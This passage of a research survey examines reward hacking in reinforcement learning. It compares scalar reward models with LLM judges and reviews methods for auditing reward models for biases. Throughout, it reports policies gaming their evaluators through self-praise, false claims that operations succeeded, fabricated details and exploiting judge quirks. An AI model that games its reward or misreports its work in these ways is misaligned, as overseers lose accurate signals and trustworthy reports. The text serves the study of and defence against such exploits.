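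Most exploits are subtler. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained the same policy on the same rubrics twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 updates, they looked at the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit, and measured what share all three members of a reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

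The medical policies were also tested on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of health questions. The one trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The one trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.316 and was still improving at the end of training. In repeats of the GPT-4o-mini run on medical questions, wrong credits rose about as much with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters as with the original 7-billion-parameter policy, which fits the earlier finding that policy size makes little difference.

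Training also widened the gap between the two judges. On responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about twice as many medical criteria as gpt-oss-120b, and nearly four times as many science criteria. Over the training runs, it wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria, because the policy kept producing more of what GPT-4o-mini overrated.

Developers have had similar problems when building models for release. Alibaba's Qwen team trained *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) to predict how a computer would respond to an action, such as what a terminal would print after a command. The model learned to add remarks that the operation had gone well and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. In response, the team took a tenth of the reward from programs that checked the prediction, and told the judge to require an exact match wherever the right output was fully determined.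 It also showed the judge only the prediction, so that self-praise in the model's reasoning could not affect the score.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a clearer collapse. Its developers used a generative reward model as the main source of reward and tracked quality with an Elo rating, computed from head-to-head comparisons. Under their first recipe, the rating peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. The rating levelled off early under a second recipe and kept improving throughout only under the final one. The developers found that rewards based on the reward model's preference probabilities became nearly maximal for trivial differences in quality, so they used its verdicts on pairs of responses instead. They also subtracted a length penalty because the reward model favoured long responses.

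A policy can learn to exploit an evaluator even if the evaluator is a fixed, deterministic and entirely readable program rather than a neural network. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests programs that check a policy's decisions and the reasons for them. The researchers deliberately weakened one stage of the checking in each program and compared the results with training on an exact reward. With one lenient checker, the policy lost some true reward in every replication, and it exploited another checker even more.

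### How long a flaw stays unexploited

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which flaws a judge has, so it is hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known flaw. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded each response by a rubric. A second copy looked only for a particular feature, such as certain words, and the training reward was

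$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The policy, Qwen3-4B, saw only the total, while the researchers tracked the two parts separately. They dated the onset of hacking to the point where the gap between the two rewards had widened and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

The researchers tried four features on two sets of tasks: VerInstruct, which tests how well a model follows instructions, and HealthBench. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations.

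| Rewarded feature | Onset on VerInstruct | Onset on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | Update 116 | Update 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | No hacking | Update 68 |
| Self-praise | Update 478 | Update 460 |
| A particular format | Update 301 | No hacking |

The bonus was the same size in every setting, so its size can't explain why hacking began as early as update 68 in one setting and as late as update 478 in another. Wang and colleagues measured how often each feature occurred in good and bad responses during the first 60 updates, before any hacking had begun. They expressed this as an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good responses. If a feature appeared in 20 per cent of good responses and 30 per cent of bad ones, for example, the ratio would be 0.25 divided by 0.43, or 0.58. On both sets of tasks, hacking began earlier for features with higher ratios.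 The policy took longest to exploit self-praise, which had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, while the feature it exploited first on each set had a ratio slightly above 1. This is probably because training reinforces everything in a successful response, so features that often accompany good work become more common too.

Once a policy had found a shortcut, its use of that shortcut usually rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 updates. The exception was the format bonus on VerInstruct, which the policy was slow to exploit. This bonus required a format that Qwen3-4B often failed to produce even when asked to, succeeding only 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features.

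Training with an added flaw sometimes left the policy worse than when it started. Without an added flaw, training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but with the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues suspect that hacking was absent in two settings because the rewarded features were rare in those tasks, and that the policy might have found them with longer training. If so, a run without hacking may only mean that the policy has not yet found the judge's flaw. The flaws in this study were simple and artificial, and the "unbiased" reward came from a judge that also had weaknesses. Real flaws may overlap and take longer to trace. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines whether developers can predict, before training, which flaw a policy will exploit first.

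### Runs without hacking

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, describe a judge that their policy did not hack. The judge is a 26-billion-parameter model from their company, FuturixAI, built on Qwen3.8-27B. It reads a mathematics problem and a response, along with the question of whether the final answer is correct. It writes no text. A trained output layer gives the probability of "correct", which the researchers average over both orders of the two options. They then calibrate the result, so that about 80 per cent of the responses scored 0.8 are in fact correct:

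$$r = \sigma(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b)$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$, and $\sigma$ turns the adjusted value back into a probability. With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, for example, a raw probability of 0.80 would become 0.71. The researchers set $a$ and $b$ using 1,024 labelled responses from other models, then kept them fixed. The judge has all five properties of a frozen reward model, including a deterministic score, although it works from a question written in words.

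They trained Qwen3-1.7B against this judge for 100 updates, or 25,600 responses, and checked every response against the answer key. The policy's accuracy on the MATH500 problem set rose from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent. Training on the answer key itself gave 76.9 per cent, and training on random rewards gave 72.8 per cent. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, whereas hacking would have pushed the reward above the accuracy.

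However, 100 updates is a short run. In the study with injected flaws, only two of the six cases of hacking had begun by then, and the deception that Liu and colleagues saw did not rise sharply until at least 700 updates. The policy was also small, and Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each reward only once. It is also unclear whether the special output layer explains these results. A comparison judge used the same base model, prompt and calibration procedure but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions. It undervalued correct answers by more, but it also improved the policy, to 75.5 per cent, and its average reward stayed below the true accuracy too. The difference between the two policies was within the noise.

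In a further run of 50 updates on problems that the policy mostly failed, the calibrated judge became overconfident. It gave an average reward of 0.28, although only 17 per cent of the answers were correct. But the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9 to 10 per cent, so the policy was not learning to exploit this error. An evaluator can be wrong on average without being hacked if its mistakes don't follow a pattern that the policy can learn to exploit.

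Developers can also change how the policy learns and leave the evaluator alone. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that an exploit is often a narrow peak in the reward. If a small change to a response makes its score plunge, the score probably depended on a quirk and not on quality. Their method steers the policy towards broader peaks by maximising

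$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(x, y)\,] - \gamma\, \|\nabla J\|^2$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla J$ measures how sharply the reward changes as the policy's weights change. To apply the penalty, the training program computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly in that direction and computes the gradient again. This extra work lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little because generating the responses takes over seven seconds.

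Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on both kinds of evaluator. A trained reward model scored general responses, and a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, scored answers to grade-school math problems.

| Training | With a reward model: win rate of a 3B policy | With a judge: true accuracy of a 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% |
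| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2% | 67.8% |

The two columns can't be compared directly, so the collapse to 1.9 per cent doesn't show that the judge is easier to exploit than the reward model. The tasks, policies and measures of success all differ, and the judge was a very small model. The researchers also stopped the reward model runs early, based on the win rate during training, which would have hidden any later collapse. Comparisons within each column are more useful. With the same judge and the same prompts, accuracy ended anywhere between 1.9 and 67.8 per cent, depending only on how the policy learned. Any figure for how exploitable an evaluator is therefore holds only for a particular training method.

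The KL penalty clearly helped in these runs, but Gao and colleagues found that it acted only like early stopping, and it did not prevent the hacking that Liu and colleagues observed. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that if the evaluator overrates a broad range of responses, the gradient penalty may lead the policy to them. The invented usage policies that fooled gpt-oss-120b across many different requests might be such a case, but nobody has tested the gradient penalty on them.

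### Direct comparisons of the two designs

The closest thing to a direct comparison of reward hacking comes from Alibaba. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two creative-writing policies from Qwen3-32B-Base, one with a scalar reward model and the other with a generative judge that compares two responses, writes a critique and scores each from 0 to 10. They had noticed that policies trained on scalar rewards often appended long explanations of how well a response met the user's requirements, even when it did not. They tracked both policies with an evaluation reward model. The policy trained with the judge improved steadily, and they report that it resisted reward hacking better.

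The two runs differed in training algorithm as well as evaluator. The scalar run used GRPO, while the judge run used a new algorithm that picks one response from each group at random and gives each of the others +1 if it beats that response and −1 if it doesn't. This reward ignores the size of a score, so an absurdly high score does no more damage than a narrow win. The new algorithm could therefore account for some of the resistance. The judge had also been trained on preference data, so the experiment is weak evidence about an off-the-shelf model with a prompt.

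Other comparisons do not measure reward hacking. *SHE* (2025) describes a system that judges how relevant products are to a shopper's search. Adding a scalar reward model to its training raised a standard accuracy measure from 77.04 to 77.31, and a generative one raised it to 77.66, both small gains on a narrow task. Lee and colleagues found that a judge queried directly matched or beat a reward model distilled from its verdicts, but they compared the quality of finished policies and did not track how the gold reward changed under further training.

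Agnihotri and Kapoor compared evaluators on fixed sets of responses, with no policy training against them. They measured how often an evaluator ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Their calibrated judge did so 81 per cent of the time. An ordinary judge with the same base model and a well-known scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, both scored 71 per cent, although the scalar model has only 8 billion parameters. On two benchmarks built from preference pairs, which resemble a scalar model's training data, Skywork-Reward-V2 gave more accurate probabilities than either judge. The more accurate design therefore depends on the task, and Liu and colleagues' results with judges show that accuracy on fixed responses can be a poor predictor of what happens in training.

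None of these studies cleanly compares a scalar reward model with a prompted judge under one gold measure. A clean comparison would start from a single base model, give both evaluators the same information about what counts as good, and train identical policies against them for at least a thousand updates. People or an answer key would have to supply the gold reward, since a policy can exploit a gold judge. Gao and colleagues' experiment lacks only the judge, and Liu and colleagues' experiment lacks only the scalar model and a gold standard that the policy cannot exploit. So far, the claim that fixed reward models are harder to exploit has no direct experimental support, and the one comparison that tracked hacking favours the judge, although it has confounds.

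## Inspecting a scalar reward model

A reward model that is no harder to exploit than a judge could still be safer if testers can find its flaws before the policy does. This argument is strongest for open-weight reward models, because anyone can download one, query it without limit and record all its weights and activations. Researchers have used this access to score every possible short answer, to have language models search for biases, and to study the network's internal activity. They have found flaws, including in some of the highest-ranked models. But most of their methods would also work on a pinned judge.

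### Scoring every one-token answer

Researchers can score every one-token response to a prompt, though not every possible response. Christian, Kirk and colleagues did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine of the models came from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. The researchers gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", supplied each token in its vocabulary as the answer, and sorted the tokens by score. Because this covers the whole vocabulary, no one-token answer to that prompt can score higher than the one at the top of the model's list. Reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens and those built on Meta's Llama 3 about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of program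 code.

Models with similar leaderboard positions produced quite different lists, even when they came from the same developer. One developer's Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, placed "sonder", a word coined in 2012, near the top, and gave its lowest scores mainly to violent words and slurs. The same developer's Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mainly to fragments of code.

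The researchers also compared the models with people, using a website where 12,515 users had ranked more than 7,000 things, people and concepts by choosing between pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.55 between two reward models, which means that they ordered about 78 per cent of pairs the same way, and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users, or about 65 per cent of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM, the model with 19 labelled components, ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The users were not a representative sample and saw pictures as well as names, which explains some of their disagreement with the models but not the models' disagreement with one another.

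The question's framing changed how finely the models distinguished between answers. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever, nine of the ten models separated positive words more sharply than negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but the reversal was clear in only five models. Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models are less sensitive to differences among bad responses because annotators mark only the better response in each pair. That would matter in GRPO when all the responses in a group are bad, because GRPO can magnify small differences in score.

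The most troubling results concern groups of people. The website's users ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models' average rank was about 6,600th. In the Llama-based model that favoured "freedom", "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the vocabulary. This is probably because such words appear disproportionately in responses that annotators rejected as unsafe, so the reward model learned to give the words themselves low scores. A developer who checked only benchmark accuracy would probably miss this.

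It is less clear how far these findings apply to answers of normal length. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows 65 billion two-token answers and 17 quadrillion three-token answers, far too many to score. For longer answers, the researchers used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a technique from research on attacking chatbots. It starts with a filler string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's gradients to choose promising swaps. In the Gemma-based model that favoured "LOVE", the best single token had scored 4.6, but the search soon found "LIFE" surrounded by formatting symbols, which scored 9.4. The one-token ranking had given no sign of this answer, which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts would be preferred to the best single token 99 per cent of the time.

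Some of the single-token patterns also appeared in longer answers. "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring short answers for both the greatest and the worst thing ever, which again suggests a penalty on the word rather than on its meaning in context. But many of the highest-scoring long strings were ungrammatical, and a policy that stays close to ordinary text may never write them. Christian and colleagues present their work on longer answers as a proof of concept, and they did not repeat the framing tests or the comparison with people there. The single-token results are best treated as hypotheses to test in full responses.

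### Values inherited from the base model

Most of the ten models also scored common words higher, which suggested that something from the underlying language model had carried over into the reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated this by testing ten reward models on 54 versions of the prompt. They used two categories from psychology. *Agency* covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and *communion* covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in the Llama-based ones. The pattern reversed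 for prompts about the worst thing ever.

The researchers found the same split in the language models themselves, even in versions with no training beyond text prediction. They compared the probabilities that a Gemma and a Llama model assign to each possible answer with the formula

$$\frac{p + q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is the probability under Gemma and $q$ the probability under Llama. The first factor keeps the comparison from filling up with junk. A word that rises from 10 to 30 per cent scores 0.22, while a meaningless fragment that becomes a thousand times likelier but stays below one in a billion scores almost zero. Across more than 85,000 shared tokens, "Freedom" came out highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models that the researchers tried.

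Preference training slowly weakens this inheritance. The researchers trained pairs of reward models, one on Gemma and one on Llama, with identical data and settings, and ran the full token search on a saved copy every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that was not enough in an extra experiment with reward models built on Qwen. These experiments covered only a few base models and one pair of values, so other inherited tendencies may be weaker or harder to train away.

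A developer can therefore check every comparison in the preference data and still miss the source of a bias. LLM judges probably have the same problem, because the split already exists in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, and a developer who prompts one of those models as a judge starts from the same probabilities.

### Searching for biases automatically

Token search shows which words score well, but many known exploits are patterns across a whole response, such as self-praise. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use language models to look for such patterns and describe them in plain English. They start with a topic, such as requests for help with Python code, and collect responses from six open models. The reward model scores the responses, and a language model suggests features that the high-scoring ones seem to share.

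To test a suggestion, another language model rewrites responses so that they have the feature, changing as little else as possible. The strength of the bias is the average difference in reward:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y_{\text{with } A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without } A})\,]$$

A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also compares the two versions. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model gives versions with it a higher average score but the judge prefers them less than half the time. The program keeps the most promising candidates, asks a language model for four variations on each, and repeats the cycle for five rounds. The remaining candidates are then tested on new prompts with rewriting models from three companies, which makes it less likely that one rewriter's habits explain the result. Finally, the researchers remove duplicates and any features that people would not mind.

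They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, a scalar reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The search produced 17 candidates, and ten held up on unseen prompts for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words. On questions about politics, this raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, while the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 2 per cent of the time. The search began with a typing error in one sampled response, which led to suggestions about typing errors, then doubled words, then extra spaces and finally triple spaces.

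Other biases are more worrying for safety. The reward model favoured responses that falsely claimed to keep learning from their conversations. When users asked for help with misconduct, it gave higher scores to responses that described the mistakes that get people caught. For questions about events that never happened, it favoured made-up quotations from officials. This finding led the researchers to test invented details in general, and they found that such details raised the reward by 2.5 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means a 93 per cent preference for the fabricated version, whereas the judge preferred it in only 16 per cent of comparisons.

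Wang and colleagues also tested whether the search can find a known bias. They added a bonus to the reward for one of three features, such as opening with "Sure" or using bulleted lists, and then added random noise. The language model often suggested the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. This result is less reassuring because these biases are well known, and a language model might suggest them without any evidence. The suggestions also became less reliable when nearly all or almost none of the sampled responses had the feature. The test covered only the initial suggestions, with ten trials per setting, and left out the later rounds in which the program discovers rarer features such as triple spaces.

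Biases also depend heavily on the topic. Triple spaces raised the reward by 2.4 points when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory but lowered it by 3.7 when they wanted a workplace email. Bulleted lists did not change the reward on a broad mix of prompts but raised it by 2.3 points on how-to questions, so an average over many topics can hide a strong bias in one. Some researchers also turn the whole reward model into a written rubric.

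### Looking inside the network

All the methods so far except the gradient search treat the reward model as a black box. An auditor with the weights can also try to find out how the network computes a score.

One way to make this easier is to build the score from named parts, as ArmoRM does. Models of this kind have an extra layer that learns to predict people's ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and the final reward is a weighted sum of those predictions (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*). But a label such as "safety" describes what the annotators rated, and the network may have learned something else. If good responses tend to get high ratings on every quality, a component that detects general quality could match most of the safety ratings. The LessWrong post on ArmoRM raises this problem. Rewritten pairs like those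 in the automated bias search can test for it. If a rewrite makes a response less safe and changes little else, the safety component should fall and the other 18 should hardly change.

Zhang and colleagues aim for much finer parts with a design called SARM, which places a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model. They train the autoencoder on activity from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, then discard all later layers and compute the reward directly from the features:

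$$z = \text{TopK}(W(h - b)), \qquad r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $h$ is the network's activity at the last token of the response, $W$ and $b$ are learned parameters, and TopK keeps the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, there are 65,536 features, and up to 192 can be active at once. If a feature has a strength of 40 and a weight of −0.0009, it lowers the reward by exactly 0.036. An auditor can therefore list everything that contributed to a score.

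It is hard to know what the features mean. GPT-4o names each one based on passages that activate it, and some names are more flattering than those passages justify. The feature for "ethical considerations" has a positive weight, but one of its three published examples is the stock phrase "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If that example is typical, the reward model raises scores for polite endings through a feature labeled as ethics. The half of the network that computes the features also remains unexplained.

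Zhang and colleagues showed that the features affect the score in the expected way. When they increased the weight of the feature most closely linked to safety, the scores of good responses to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed. SARM's largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of GPT-4.1 with 72.3, so a readable final step need not reduce accuracy. On the safety questions alone, it scored 91.3, below the 94.2 of an ordinary reward model from Skywork. SARM is a new kind of reward model that a developer has to train, so it does not help an auditor who receives an existing one.

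Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, attach the autoencoder to a finished reward model instead. They trained two small reward models on about 102,000 comparisons, mostly about safety, and looked for features that differ between the responses annotators chose and those they rejected:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the total activity of feature $i$ on chosen and rejected responses, and $C$ is a constant that stops rare features from getting extreme scores. If the totals are 300 and 100 and $C$ is 100, the score is 0.4. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 of the 16,384 features. On a sample of 500 features, GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human annotators more than 80 per cent of the time.

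To test whether these features matter, the researchers used them to find the 0.5 per cent of training comparisons that most strongly taught safety, about 500 pairs. They flipped the labels on those pairs and trained a new reward model. In the smaller model, the safety score on RewardBench fell from 92.3 to 83.1, while the score for ordinary chat barely changed. Flipping ten times as many labels at random had almost no effect on safety. The method can also repair data, since removing the 4 per cent of pairs that taught safety least raised the safety score to 94.2. These experiments required the training data, which an auditor may not get along with the weights.

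To avoid the effort of training an autoencoder, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, reused ones that other researchers had trained on the base model. They targeted a preference for Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. They produced 500 pairs of responses with the same wording, one formatted and one plain, and found the ten features that reacted most strongly and consistently to the formatting. Setting those features to zero during scoring, without changing the reward models' weights, raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six models on a set of hard comparisons in which the worse response looks better.

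The borrowed autoencoders worked well only in the first ten layers. Beyond those, the reward model's activity differed too much from the base model's, and the errors grew by orders of magnitude. Formatting was a convenient target because it leaves its traces mainly in the second to fourth layers. But preference training seems to have changed the later layers most, and an auditor wants to understand those changes. Even in the early layers, passing the activity through the autoencoder shifted the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points before the researchers removed any feature.

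Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use a simpler tool that needs no autoencoder. To study hedging, for instance, they give the reward model the same answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The difference between the two averages of internal activity gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then subtract the part of the activity that lies along it:

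$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha$ at 1, this removes the direction completely, and the reward model computes its score from what is left.

The researchers tested this on five reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B. Before the edit, hedging a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. The edit reduced the penalty on hedging in all five. It also reduced length bias. An older model overrated long answers, while newer ones, trained on data chosen to prevent this, sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The edits lowered general accuracy only slightly, at most from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. However, their strength must be chosen carefully. When responses stated how confident they were, a full-strength edit doubled the link between the confidence the reward model favoured and correctness in one Skywork model, but cut it by more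 than half in another.

The method did not cleanly remove sycophancy. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, the models scored the user's wrong answer higher in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing the direction for agreement also made the models agree less with users who were right, or caused other problems. The models' preferences for the writing style of particular language models seemed similarly hard to separate from real quality. An auditor can therefore detect and measure a bias without being able to remove it.

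### Which methods would work on a judge

These methods all work on a saved copy of a reward model, even if the model's weights later change. Christian and colleagues, for example, searched copies saved in the middle of training. Fixed weights matter only after the inspection, to keep the findings valid, and a pinned judge has fixed weights too.

| Method | Access it needs | Does it need a scalar output? | On a pinned judge |
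|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring every token | Queries | A fine-grained score helps | Yes, but expensive if the judge reasons first |
| Gradient search for longer answers | Weights | Yes, or a score read from probabilities | Yes for direct scoring, difficult with written reasoning |
| Automated bias search | Queries | No | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders | Weights | No, but it makes attribution simpler | Probably |
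| Linear edits | Weights | No, but it makes attribution simpler | Probably |

The automated bias search is the easiest method to apply to LLM judges. Wang and colleagues note that either side of their comparison can be a reward model or a judge, and they measured a hosted judge's preferences on every pair in their experiment. This kind of audit therefore requires neither access to the model's weights nor a scalar output, although they have not yet run the full search on a generative reward model.

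Token search suits a scalar reward model better than an LLM judge, mainly because it takes less computation. A judge that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per grade would produce 256 million tokens to grade every token in Gemma's vocabulary as a response to a single prompt. If it graded from 0 to 9, it could also give those responses only ten different scores. A judge that scores directly, without writing out reasoning, avoids both problems if the auditor averages its possible scores, weighted by probability. Gradient search would also work on a direct-scoring judge. In a reasoning judge, the randomly sampled tokens between the response and the score interrupt the gradient calculation.

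For methods that look inside the network, having the weights matters most. A reward model is still easier to inspect, because its whole judgment ends up in the activity at one token, which a single layer turns into a number. A reasoning judge spreads its judgment over hundreds of tokens, so an auditor would have to decide where to look. However, Sun and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained on a base model also work on its instruction-tuned version. An off-the-shelf judge is an instruction-tuned model with a grading prompt, so these autoencoders may fit it better than they fit a reward model whose later layers have changed.

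### What audits miss, and what they change

Two of these teams examined the same Skywork-V2-8B file, and their results show how much an audit depends on its method. Wang and colleagues found the triple-space bias and the preference for invented details. Fein and colleagues found that the model favoured a user's wrong answer 31 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues' automated search had included a topic on users who firmly believe a misconception, but reported no bias there. The two studies posed the problem differently, so the results don't contradict each other. But a developer who had commissioned only the automated search could have concluded that sycophancy was not a problem.

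Several of the methods also rely on a language model to decide what counts as a flaw. The automated search reports a bias only when Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagrees with the reward model, and GPT-4o names the features in SARM and provides the safety ratings in SAFER. If the reward model and the judge both miss the same flaw, the search will miss it too. Exploits like the invented usage policies that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 in the experiments by Liu and colleagues could go undetected for this reason. An audit of a reward model may therefore depend on the same kind of judge that the reward model is supposed to improve on.

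Some audits have been used to improve reward models. Shi and colleagues used their findings to clean the data and train better reward models, but they measured the improvement on a benchmark and did not train policies with the new models. Fein and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect on a policy by using edited reward models to choose the best of 64 responses. On grade-school math problems, removing the length direction raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. The study did not examine how much a policy picks up these biases during reinforcement learning.

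Whether training exploits a bias in the reward model depends partly on what the policy already writes. Wang and colleagues found no triple spaces in the ordinary responses they checked, so a policy might never produce any for the reward model to overrate. But when users asked for support for a conspiracy theory, a third of the responses already praised their vigilance as responsible scepticism, which also raises the reward model's score. Triple spaces raise the score more on this topic, but training can start reinforcing the praise from the first update.

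## Whether a written rubric is easier to audit than a score

The best reply to the claim that reward models are the auditable option is that people can read the criteria in a judge's rubric. It took an automated search to discover that Skywork's reward model favours triple spaces, which nobody had intended. A doctor who knows nothing about neural networks could read the chest-pain rubric, notice that an empty response earns 0.2, and ask for a change. The developer could make it the same day, whereas changing how a scalar reward model scores responses usually means collecting comparisons and retraining it. A judge can also record a verdict and its reasons on every criterion for every reward, while a scalar reward model outputs only a number.

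Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI found rubrics readable enough that they set out to translate reward models into them.

### From a reward model to a rubric

Their method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), published in March 2026, searches for the rubric that makes a judge behave most like a given reward model. The judge is a reasoning model that stays fixed. For a prompt $x$ and two responses, the reward model gives a probability that the first is better, and the judge gives its own probability after reading the rubric. ARGO looks for the rubric with the smallest average gap between the two:

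$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{RM}}(y_1 > y_2 \mid x),\; p_{\text{judge}}(y_1 > y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\right]$$

Suppose the reward model gives the first response a 90 per cent chance of being better. If a rubric leads the judge to put that chance at 70 per cent, the gap, measured by KL divergence, is 0.12. If the rubric leads the judge to put it at 10 per cent, the gap is 1.76. The measure therefore penalises a judge far more for confidently preferring the other response than for preferring the same response with less confidence.

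The researchers use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the rubrics. In each round, the writer model produces a batch of candidate rubrics, each with criteria and a scoring scheme. The judge grades pairs of responses using each rubric, and the program measures how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. An update then makes the writer model more likely to produce rubrics like the best ones. The program then reviews the round's attempts and rewrites the writer model's prompt to include notes on what worked.

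Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people who resembled ordinary ChatGPT users (population A) and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well (population B). The rubric for population A put relevance and concrete deliverables above accuracy, and described such deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also listed biases in the reward model, which seemed to give higher scores to responses that sounded confident or accepted the user's premise, and lower scores to caution when the user invited a guess. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on these preferences could make a model flatter users, as happened with GPT-4o. The rubric for population B gave more weight to accuracy and following instructions. It penalised invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email,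 and favoured refusals of under 60 words. The two groups also judged different prompts and responses, so their preferences may not explain all of the differences between the rubrics.

For a third reward model, which compared web pages, the rubric ranked content and layout above working features. In one example, the model preferred a page with broken buttons. An auditor can read findings like these in minutes and object to them, which is hard to do with a list of 65,536 network features.

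### What the rubric leaves out

On new pairs of responses for population A, judges using the learned rubrics agreed with the reward model about 76 per cent of the time. Rubrics trained on people's raw choices reached only about 64 per cent. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices, leaving a clearer pattern for a rubric to capture. The better rubrics therefore describe the reward model, including its mistakes, and may describe what people wanted less accurately.

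Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement, so 76 per cent is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A GRPO group of eight responses contains 28 pairs, and at this rate the rubric-guided judge would order about seven of them differently from the reward model. When Christian and colleagues compared reward models on short answers, two different models agreed on about 78 per cent of pairs. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but a rubric may predict its own reward model's preferences no better than another reward model would.

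Disagreement between the reward model and the judge hardly matters when the reward model favours one response by only 52 to 48. An auditor would want the disagreements sorted by the size of the reward gap, because a policy can gain the most reward where the gap is large and the rubric can't explain it.

Rare biases are a bigger problem. If a quirk decides one comparison in 200, a rubric that omits it loses at most half a percentage point of agreement, so ARGO's optimization only weakly favors including it. Policy training can then make the quirk common. Such a rubric is good for identifying a reward model's broad preferences, but an auditor who reads only the rubric cannot conclude that a bias it doesn't mention is absent.

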